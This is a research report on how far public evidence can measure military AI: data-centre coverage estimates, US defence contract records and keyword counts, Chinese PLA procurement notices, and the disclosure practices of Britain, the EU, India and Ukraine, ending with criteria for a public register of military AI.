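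The lack of permits matters most for forecasts. In the United States, a permit may give the number of buildings and a schedule. At Horinger, Epoch could see one new building under construction and estimated from the pace of earlier ones that it would open in February 2028. Epoch's only source for a possible second phase, with up to 50 buildings, is an unconfirmed report.

### What stays out of sight

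Epoch concentrates on the largest data centres, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together account for a significant amount of computing. Some of these smaller sites are in ordinary commercial buildings and lack the features that make large sites recognisable.

Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which the researchers expect to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

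The dataset has grown quickly since it began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. The December estimate is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch calculates coverage by comparing the sites with its estimate of all AI chips sold, so errors in either one affect the result. The missing share includes many ordinary sites that nobody has researched yet, so it doesn't measure hidden capacity.

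**Tenants.** Knowing who owns a building often doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret and may cover only part of a site. In China, even the owner can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at a large site in Inner Mongolia as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

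**Training or inference.** The same building can train models or run them, and its cooling towers look the same either way. Outsiders therefore rely on company statements and news reports to learn how a site is used. VNET, which operates the Ulanqab campus, has said that the campus handles training. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Huawei chips and intends to use it only for inference. Even if those sources are right, DeepSeek could later use the data centre for training without altering the building.

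A training run can be larger than any single site could support. The Information reports that Google has linked data centres in Ohio, and others across Nebraska and Iowa, with fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. Epoch's dataset would list such sites separately if they were far enough apart. Estimates can also be too high. Data centres use on average only 60–80 per cent of their power capacity, so multiplying a site's full capacity by the number of days in a year would overstate how much computing it did.

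A large data centre built for an army would need the same cooling and power as a commercial one, so an analyst who knew its location could estimate its size in the same way. Finding it would be harder, because Epoch's researchers mostly learn of sites from announcements and news reports, which a defence ministry can avoid. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centres without already knowing where they are. A fence and guarded gates wouldn't prove that a site is military, since companies also protect buildings that hold billions of dollars' worth of chips. If the army rents computing from a cloud company, there may be no separate building to photograph, and the best public evidence would be the contract.

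## What do US public records show about military AI purchases?

By March 2026, US federal agencies had committed about $7.2 billion under contracts whose descriptions mention AI, most of it probably for the armed forces. The same contracts allow spending of up to $91.8 billion. The records don't show how much of either sum pays for AI. A search for the word also misses AI that the Defense Department buys as part of a vehicle or a cloud service.

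### Where purchases appear

Federal officials report most contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), and anyone can look them up on USAspending.gov. Agencies reported about $755 billion of obligations to FPDS for fiscal year 2024, according to *Federal Spending Transparency* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Each record lists the supplier, the amount obligated, an industry code and a short description. Civilian contracts usually appear online within five days, but the Defense Department's take 90 days, according to *About the Data* (2025), the website's guide to its own figures. The delay is meant to reduce risk to military operations, according to the department's procurement rules. Officials don't report a contract to FPDS if the required details are classified or if disclosing them would compromise national security.

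Other records cover different stages of a purchase:

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | Main gap for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices to suppliers | What an agency wants to buy | Before the award | Often no price |
| Award announcements | Supplier and value, sometimes the obligation | Around the time of the award | Smaller contracts |
| Contract database | Supplier, obligation, description | 90 days after signing | Classified contracts |
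| Budget documents | Planned spending by programme | Usually before the fiscal year | Classified programmes, actual purchases |
| AI use-case inventories | What each agency uses AI for | Yearly | The whole Defense Department |
| Audits | How selected purchases went | A year or more later | Everything outside the sample |

The inventories' most serious gap is in military AI. Most executive agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO's auditors instead worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the department.

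Subcontracts are also hard to follow, which matters when an AI developer sells through a larger contractor. The main contractor must report any subcontract worth $30,000 or more. *About the Data* warns that some reports arrive late or have missing values, and that contractors often reported the same subcontract repeatedly, so the reported subcontracts sometimes added up to more than the main contract. Controls introduced in March 2025 should prevent further duplicates.

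### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Defense Department buys much of its newest AI through "other transaction agreements", which are largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook. The department can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. Its contracting officers write the terms for each agreement instead of using standard clauses, so they can accommodate a company that worries about its intellectual property or lacks the kind of accounting system the government normally requires.

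This flexibility makes costs harder to control. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that officials consider reduced oversight of contractors' costs a risk, and that many of them switch to standard contracts when production begins. GAO also found that the department doesn't track information it needs to judge whether the agreements work as intended.

Federal contract obligations do not include money spent through other transactions, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* excludes from its definition of a contract action. Agencies reported spending $18.4 billion through other transactions in fiscal year 2024, $2.2 billion more than the year before, according to GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025).

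USAspending.gov leaves the agreements out, but a determined reader can find them in FPDS. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, found that for a brief period in January 2025, FPDS showed the details only to people who logged in with an account tied to their name and address. Two helpdesk employees told him the change was intentional. Anonymous access returned by 28 January, without an explanation from the agency that runs both websites.

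In 2025 the department signed agreements of this kind with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. But it initially obligated only about 1 per cent of the ceiling on OpenAI's agreement. GAO does not report how much the department has obligated under the four agreements.

Some agreements go to a consortium, a group of companies that divides the work among its members. In July 2022 the department told its contracting offices to report which members were doing the work. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements*, an earlier report on these consortia, the department's fiscal 2022 report to Congress gave one combined total of obligations for all consortia. A reader of the report to Congress could not have traced the money to a particular AI company.

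### Counting contracts that mention AI

The longest public count of federal AI contracts comes from three reports for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched records from the data company Leadership Connect for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description.

| | 2022 report | 2024 report | 2026 report |
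|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Oct 2016–Jan 2022 | Jan 2022–Sep 2023 | Sep 2023–Mar 2026 |
| Contracts in the batch | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Obligated | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Obligated as a share of potential value | 74% | 15% | 8% |
| Defense Department's potential value | $269 million | $4.3 billion | $90.7 billion |
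| Defense Department's share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |

The latest batch has 3.6 times as many contracts as the one before, but it covers 30 months instead of 20. The number of contracts per month rose from about 24 to 58, or 2.4-fold.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The report lists 657 Defense Department contracts for 2024, more than the 489 in that year's entire batch. This may be a running total, since the department's 254 contracts from the 2022 report plus 403 new ones would make 657. Some of the dollar figures may be running totals too. The 2026 report says the potential value of the department's contracts rose by 1,605 per cent, but its dollar figures imply a rise of about 2,000 per cent. The growth rates are best treated as approximate.

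In the 2026 report, the Defense Department has 1,319 contracts. That is about three-quarters of the batch, unless that number is also a running total. The Department of Health and Human Services is second with 134, and NASA is third with 71. Health and Human Services' contracts have a potential value of $138 million, less than 1/600 of the Defense Department's.

The potential value needs particular care because most of it comes from contracts under which the government may later place separate orders. Several companies can also hold contracts under one shared ceiling. If ten companies shared a ceiling of $1 billion and an analyst credited the full amount to each, the total would be $10 billion. Denford and colleagues don't explain how they treated shared ceilings.

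Obligations have also grown fast, but the department had obligated only about a thirteenth of the potential value in the 2026 report, partly because contracts signed in early 2026 had barely begun when the data ended. By setting large ceilings, the department has made it easy to buy much more AI, though it may not do so.

Denford and colleagues see signs of a maturing market in the arrival of large suppliers and the growing use of fixed prices. But they think the government is still experimenting, partly because 87 per cent of the firms hold only one or two contracts.

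### Audits and budgets

GAO's 2026 review took the opposite approach, examining a few purchases closely. It covered 13 AI acquisitions at four departments and agencies, which involved 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the 13 were military:

| Acquisition | Buyer | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | Answers questions as a chatbot |
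| Cyclops | Army | Improves targeting for the XM-30 combat vehicle |
| Project Linchpin | Army | Provides shared AI infrastructure and testing |
| Maven | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Finds possible targets in images for people to assess |

GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety and warns that they don't represent all federal AI purchases, so its review can't be used to confirm or correct the Brookings total. The classified list of more than 200 activities isn't comparable with the 1,319 military contracts either, because one activity can require several contracts. GAO's sample averaged more than three contracts per acquisition.

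GAO's review is much better evidence of what the contracts contained, because GAO read them and interviewed the officials responsible. For example, Maven officials said their early contracts lacked AI-related requirements, so they could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries. They added more specific terms to later contracts. Someone comparing the early and later contracts might therefore think Maven's AI work had grown, when some of the change was only in how officials described it.

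Budget documents also show planned spending. The Defense Department's request for fiscal year 2026 included its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. That line covers drones and other uncrewed vehicles as well as software. Only $200 million of it was specifically for AI and automation, so estimates of the Pentagon's AI request could differ by a factor of 67, depending on whether they count the whole line or only that portion.

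Congress appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government in a 2025 law, according to GAO. These sums should differ from the Brookings figures because a budget covers one year of planned or permitted spending, while the contracts cover several years of commitments.

### How much AI is in an $821 million order?

In July 2026 the Defense Department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the work covers data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk. AI systems need well-organised data, but so do ordinary administrative systems such as payroll. The order could still easily enter a list of military AI contracts because the department's AI office supports the platform.

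The public figure is the order's announced value, which isn't enough to work out how much the department had committed or how much of the work concerns AI. The table shows the results of assuming that a tenth of the work concerns AI and that the department had committed either 8 per cent of the announced value, the average in the 2026 Brookings report, or 1 per cent, the share committed when OpenAI's agreement began.

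| | At 8% obligated | At 1% obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | $821 million | $821 million |
| Obligation | $66 million | $8.2 million |
| AI part of the obligation | $6.6 million | $0.8 million |

The announced value would be 125 times the money committed to AI in one case and 1,000 times in the other. The percentages are assumptions, and the true gap could be smaller. A keyword count can't measure this gap because it includes the whole order if an official wrote "AI" in the description and none of it otherwise.

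Counting one of the largest agreements as AI can change the national total substantially. Poulson describes an Army agreement with Microsoft, with a ceiling of $22.3 billion, for augmented-reality goggles. That is almost a quarter of the potential value of all the contracts in the 2026 Brookings report. Whether the goggles count as AI depends on what software they run, which can't be determined from the ceiling.

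### What a search for "AI" misses

Some contracts that match the search have little to do with AI. In a health agency's records, for example, "AI" can stand for avian influenza. That confusion probably has little effect on the Defense Department's total. A large contract that mentions AI in passing is a bigger problem, because its whole value counts as AI spending.

Missed purchases are probably more important. Officials working on the Army's XM-30 told GAO that one proposal for AI licences would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal, but if it had accepted and paid through the main vehicle contract, under a description such as "infantry combat vehicle", the search would have missed the spending.

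The Brookings results also suggest that the search mostly finds services and software. Two industry categories (professional and technical services, and information businesses) account for 98 per cent of the spending, although many of the contracts have no industry code yet. Companies that build vehicles and weapons normally fall under manufacturing.

Agencies sometimes receive AI they did not request. When the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, bought software to track maintenance, the supplier included a chatbot. A supplier could also add AI to software that an armed force already uses, and public records might show no new contract.

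Cloud contracts also hide spending on AI. Officials at Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards. If an armed force runs a model on computers rented under a general cloud contract, much of the cost of its AI appears as cloud computing.

Even where AI is the main purchase, the description may not mention it. *About the Data* says that some descriptions consist of administrative codes or contain no meaningful information. Project names don't help much either, since only one of GAO's 13 acquisitions, a chatbot service for federal agencies called USAi, has "AI" in its name.

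Researchers could measure these errors with two tests. GAO's 44 contracts and agreements all involve AI, so researchers could check what share of them have public descriptions containing the search terms. They could also read a random selection of the 1,743 Brookings contracts to see how many really concern AI. Denford and colleagues report neither test, so their total could be too high or too low, and the known problems aren't enough to tell which.

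### From AI to "super intelligence"

The search terms became less reliable on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the order as saying that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Existing contracts keep their wording.

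AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds. The government's term, "super intelligence", is much broader and for now covers everything that US law already defines as AI. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A Navy document can therefore use "super intelligence" for a simple program that sorts photographs of ships.

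The order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition to Congress. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the proposal must address whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing one. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only the most capable systems, a count of "super intelligence" contracts would no longer measure the same thing as the Brookings series.

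The armed forces adopted the new wording quickly. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that a Navy memo in October applied it to official correspondence, websites and reports to Congress, and gave senior commands 30 days to check their published material. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes and requests to industry continue, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), so anyone searching by office now has to use both names.

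On 30 October the Navy announced that it would ask companies for ways to "leverage Super Intelligence" in designing its next attack submarine, the SSN(X). The notice's one-sentence description of the work, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Navy seeks 'Super Intelligence' concepts for SSN(X) layout* (2026), doesn't mention AI, and the notice doesn't specify which tools would qualify. The competition opened in November, with proposals due by 7 December, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy opens SSN(X) design competition*.

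Any awards may take the form of other transaction agreements. A search for "AI" on USAspending.gov would then miss them, both because the website omits such agreements and because the description uses a different term.

The old wording still appears elsewhere. On 20 October, three weeks after the order, the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued standard contract language for "Unbiased AI Principles", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The templates implement an earlier presidential order with "AI" in its title. Contracts for language models could therefore contain both the old and new terms for some time.

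Nobody outside the government can yet measure the order's effect on the Defense Department's contract records, because they become public after a 90-day delay. A contract signed on the day of the order will not appear until 28 December 2026. If matching contracts continue at the recent rate of 58 a month and officials use the new term in half of them, a search for "AI" alone would find 29 a month, and purchases would seem to have halved.

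Researchers can avoid most of this error by searching for both full phrases. The abbreviation "SI" will be harder to use because it can also stand for systems integration, a common item in defence contracts. Researchers should also publish the number of matches for each term, so readers can see how much of any change comes from the new vocabulary.

### The dispute over disclosure

The Defense Department gives operational reasons for its 90-day delay in publishing contract data. Recent contracts could show an opponent which equipment forces urgently need. The case for secrecy is stronger for contracts with classified details, because even a supplier's name can reveal something about a programme.

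The argument for other transaction agreements is mostly commercial. Defence Department officials told GAO that the agreements can be adapted to each project and attract companies that have not worked with the department before. Some AI developers might decline to sell to the department if it had to use its standard terms. This supports flexible terms but doesn't explain why the agreements should be hard to find.

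In a November 2023 study that Poulson quotes, GAO warned that the public and policymakers would lack complete information until Congress required agencies to report these agreements to USAspending.gov. Poulson also objects to their exclusion from the website. The case for including them is strong, because FPDS already publishes many of the records. Adding those records to USAspending.gov, which is easier to use, would reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service, since it can presumably use both sites.

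The White House's Office of Management and Budget advises that agencies may need more transparency in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Denford and colleagues argue that the benefits of defence spending on AI must be weighed against the consequences for individual freedom and the waging of war.

Standard contract records mainly cover money, dates, places and suppliers, which is not enough to judge the consequences of a military AI purchase. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. The public learned more about the permitted uses of a military AI system from this dispute than it would have from a standard contract record. The defence department could reasonably object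 to publishing every permitted use, because an opponent might exploit the limits.

The Pentagon's October guidance lets officials ask suppliers how they trained and tested a model and what safeguards it has, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about outputs that may break the rules. These answers go to the Pentagon, and MeriTalk mentions no requirement to publish them.

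## What can be learned about military AI purchases in China and elsewhere?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes thousands of notices about AI-related products it wants to buy or has agreed to buy. These notices show which systems interest the PLA and who supplies them, but not how much it spends on AI. Britain, the European Union, India and Ukraine also publish information about some military purchases, though nobody seems to have published a documented count of the AI contracts among them.

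### What the Chinese notices show

The PLA puts many purchases out to competition, so it has to issue notices telling suppliers what it wants. It posts some of them on its own procurement website. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, have done most of the published work on these notices.

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, for anything from toilet seats to combat drones. A search for 14 keywords in the contract names found 523 that might involve AI. The researchers read these and removed 180, since the Chinese word for "learning", for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9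 per cent of the public contracts.

About a third of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The contracts were small. The 205 with a published price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters gave a value, totaling $535.5 million, or an average of roughly $256,000 each.

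Among the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies earned more, $243 million compared with $101 million. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, while the most successful company without reported state ownership, iFlytek Digital, won 20. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of the companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

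Universities are suppliers too. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in those two years. One was to make drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

Requests for proposals often describe a system in more detail than the later award does. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, none of them for a major weapon system. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

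More recent notices name particular AI models. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, another unit asked for a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of notices in six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report in November 2026 also relied on procurement records, for servers to run such models in a command system.

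### The $1.6 billion estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. CBS News still used this figure in December 2026, in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, but dated the study to 2020.

The contracts the researchers found were worth at least $49 million. The much larger estimate matches 1.9 per cent of the PLA's equipment budget, which they put at about $86 billion. But 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the number of public contracts, and its share of the money could be very different, because a contract for a warship counts the same as one for a $1,300 alarm detection system. The calculation also assumes that AI is as common in secret contracts as in public ones.

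A more direct calculation gives about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, if all 343 contracts averaged $240,000. The published estimate is 13 times that annual figure. It could still be right, since the largest AI projects are probably classified, but the notices aren't enough to show that it is. The researchers call their estimate a minimum, but the only minimum their data can support is the $49 million.

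Fedasiuk and colleagues use the $1.6 billion estimate as the low end of their range for China and conclude that Chinese military spending on AI is probably on a par with American spending.

### What the notices leave out

The 2020 collection provides unusual evidence about classified purchases because it included the names of many notices whose details were secret. About a quarter of all the notices were marked confidential or secret, including 52 per cent of statements of what a unit needed but only 12 per cent of contract awards. A keyword search of the secret notices' names could test whether AI is more common among them than among the public ones, but it couldn't reveal anything about purchases that the PLA never lists.

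The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The researchers don't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, but they invite readers with questions to contact them. CSET released the raw award data from its 2021 study, which makes that study easier to check. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown Foundation's findings, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

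Some Chinese authorities also block foreign visitors from their websites, so a researcher abroad who can't open a page doesn't know whether it was deleted or only blocked. Trying again through a connection inside China can help show which, but a dated copy saved when the notice first appeared is much better evidence.

Tenders that lead to no purchase are a particularly serious problem in studies of chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. The number of purchases could be lower, because WireScreen reports failed tenders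 and supplier shortages, and a single purchase can produce a request, an award and a later correction.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) handles this better by stating whether each of its examples led to a contract. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, had asked for two Nvidia A800 chips and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six and a half months. The buyers were not military units, and some had only indirect ties to the defence industry.

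Even an award doesn't prove that the supplier delivered. Researchers can look for cancellation notices. The PLA and defence companies published 2,845 modifications and annulments in 2020, probably including many cancellations. Researchers can also look for evidence of use. Reuters compared procurement notices with patents and found demand for Huawei chips and use of them by organisations affiliated with the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick found a laboratory's request for sixteen Nvidia H100s and say there were hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware, but they say they can't assess how widely the PLA uses it.

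McFaul and colleagues sorted procurement notices with keyword lists and an OpenAI language model, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. If both methods made the same mistake, nobody had to review the notice. They could easily do so, because the keywords included "software", "server" and "data", and the definition given to the model covered anything that "may involve" AI. The researchers also checked a sample of the information that the model extracted, but they don't report an error rate.

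Categories of use are even less reliable. Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their labels with those of an AI research assistant, and the two agreed in only half the cases. Agreement rose to 62 per cent after one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by use because the notices often contain too little detail to determine the intended use. They compared the machine translations with the original Chinese for the requests they analysed.

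Some errors come from the buyers. Costello found that they often disguised American chips in their records as part of "domestic" Chinese servers, so a search for "Nvidia" would miss those chips.

### Is the PLA buying more AI?

The number of AI-related awards rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 per cent increase, but their numbers give 20 per cent. The known value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. McFaul and colleagues left out January to April of both years because part of the data for early 2023 is missing.

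They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases. That is plausible, but the PLA may also have published a larger share of them. According to SecurityWeek, China introduced new rules on competitive bidding for military equipment in 2024. More competition could lead to more public notices even if purchases stayed the same.

Comparing the two CSET studies would be a worse way to measure growth because their methods and buyers differ. The 2021 study found 343 contracts in eight months, and the later one found 3.6 times as many, with 1,249 awards in eight months of 2024. But the later study also used hundreds of keywords instead of 14 and counted virtual reality and many data systems as AI-related. State-owned companies, academies and other bodies outside the PLA's main service branches awarded almost half of the earlier contracts, while most of the buyers in the later study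 were part of the PLA.

### Britain, the EU, India and Ukraine

**United Kingdom.** Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, public bodies publish most of their larger purchases on a single website, Find a Tender. The notices cover a purchase from early planning to the end of the contract. For most contracts above £5 million, buyers must also set performance measures and publish the results, which are closer to evidence of delivery than anything in the Chinese notices. The Act covers the Ministry of Defence, but buyers can withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets, and some defence and intelligence contracts are exempt. Commercial data firms track AI contracts across the British public sector, but a researcher who wanted a count of military AI contracts with a published method would probably have to produce one.

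The European Union's Tenders Electronic Daily is a free database of public tenders and awards from all member states, including some from their armed forces. Its main gap comes from Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets governments withhold information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. They can also use the article to buy arms outside the normal procurement rules. The database's product codes date from 2008 and include one for unmanned aircraft but none for AI, so a researcher would have to search the descriptions in more than 20 languages.

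The European Defence Fund is easier to study. It has a budget of about €7.3 billion for 2021–27, and the European Commission publishes a description of each project it selects, including its participants and the EU's contribution. One person could read them all and pick out the AI projects. But the fund pays for research and development, so its grants don't show what any army has bought.

**India.** The armed forces publish many tenders on a dedicated defence procurement website. The government's main military research agency, the Defence Research and Development Organisation, is largely exempt from India's freedom of information law. In July 2022 the defence ministry presented 75 AI products for military use. Such a list gives more detail about purpose than most contract records do, but it doesn't show how many of each product the forces ordered or at what price.

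Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had one of the world's most open procurement systems, Prozorro. After the invasion, the government closed most military purchasing to the public. In January 2023, journalists revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay about twice the shop price for eggs, and parliament responded by requiring the ministry to publish prices for non-lethal goods. Weapons purchases remain largely secret, so public contracts reveal little about the AI-guided drones Ukraine uses in combat.

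### What can be compared

The table shows what a researcher can usually find for purchases that are not secret.

| Item | China | UK | EU database | India | Ukraine, in wartime | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | Often | Usually | Usually | Often | Mostly non-lethal goods | Partly |
| Award | Often | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Mostly non-lethal goods | Partly |
| Value | In about 73% of AI awards | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Mostly non-lethal goods | Only if it is the same kind of value |
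| Supplier | Yes, in awards | Yes, in awards | Yes, in awards | Yes, in awards | Yes, in published contracts | Mostly, once subsidiaries are matched to parents |
| Purpose | Brief, sometimes detailed in requests | Brief | Brief | Brief | Brief | Not without a shared definition of AI |
| Delivery | No | Partly, for large contracts | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | No |

Suppliers are the best item to compare across countries. A researcher could check whether the same company sells to several armed forces, even if the records contain little detail about what it sold. Contract values must be compared more carefully, because one country may publish a contract's maximum value and another the price agreed at the award.

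### Why openness can make a state look like the largest buyer

Suppose one country spends $1 billion a year on military AI and publishes 80 per cent of its contracts by value, while another spends $2 billion and publishes 10 per cent. Public records would show $800 million for the first and $200 million for the second, so the smaller buyer would appear to spend four times as much as the larger one. If the second country then published 20 per cent, its spending would appear to double even if its actual spending hadn't changed.

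Vague descriptions have a similar effect, since a keyword search misses them even if a country publishes every contract.

The existing counts of military AI purchases don't show whether the United States or China buys more. CSET found 2,857 Chinese awards in two years, while the Brookings report lists at most 1,319 Defense Department contracts over 30 months. But the American total is about 13 times larger in money, with nearly $7 billion obligated against $535.5 million. The counts are also hard to compare because CSET searched for hundreds of terms and Brookings for little more than "AI", and because American records include some very large contracts of a kind that China probably classifies.

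Ranking countries by their military AI purchases would require an estimate of how much of each country's military purchasing is visible. One rough measure is the value of all published military contracts, whether or not they involve AI, divided by the equipment budget. If the result were 60 per cent for one country and 5 per cent for another, readers would know not to compare their AI totals directly. This measure wouldn't be enough to correct the totals, because AI contracts may be more secret than other military contracts.

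## What would a public register of military AI have to count?

A public register of military AI should list software that uses machine learning in military operations, whether an army bought it separately, received it inside a weapon or downloaded it for free. Office chatbots and cloud contracts belong in separate lists, because outsiders can rarely tell how much of either supports operations. Software has no good equivalent of SIPRI's trend-indicator value (TIV), the common unit for measuring arms transfers, so the register would have to report money, systems and computing capacity separately.

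### Testing inclusion rules on hard cases

The SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) defines a military AI capability as AI used in planning, preparing or conducting operations. This covers command, intelligence, weapons, cyber and information operations, but not logistics, health services or personnel management. According to the report, AI is seldom a standalone item and may come inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade, or as a program that several systems share.

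An earlier SIPRI project used a different rule and collected 381 weapons and unarmed military robots that could do something autonomously, such as navigate or find targets (SIPRI 2017). This rule includes a lot of automation few people would call AI. Most of the systems reported to navigate by themselves were following coordinates a person had entered.

A third rule comes from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions. It counts US programmes that explicitly mention language models or generative AI for planning, targeting, intelligence or operational decisions. It also counts permission to host such models on classified cloud systems, if that could later lead to their use in decisions.

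| Case | Operational use (Goussac and Boulanin) | Autonomous function (SIPRI, 2017) | Stated use of a language model (*Red Lines*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with onboard target recognition | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses a language model |
| Office chatbot licence | No | No | No |
| Cloud-computing contract | Only the operational part | No | Yes, if it allows classified hosting |
| Update that adds autonomy to an old weapon | Yes | Yes, if someone notices it | Usually not |
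| Open-weight model downloaded free | Yes, if used in operations | Only inside a weapon or robot | Only if a programme mentions it |

The chatbot may belong in the register, because an intelligence analyst could use the same licence as a payroll clerk. More than a million Pentagon staff use the department's AI platform, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site citing the BBC.

Cloud contracts pose a similar problem, because a rule that counts hosting would include capacity on which nobody has yet run a military model. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The companies include model developers such as OpenAI and suppliers of chips and computing such as Nvidia and Oracle.

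An army that uses a free model may leave no record of a purchase. Sometimes it pays a contractor to build a tool around the model, as in the Chinese procurement notices that specify DeepSeek, but its own engineers can also build one. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for AI-written text in governments' public documents, which can reveal AI use even when there is no contract. This method can detect AI use in office work, but it wouldn't detect a model that helps choose targets.

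The best compromise is to include an item if public evidence shows that an armed force has ordered, received or used software that relies on machine learning for an operational purpose. The five cases would then go here:

| Case | Place in the register |
|---|---|
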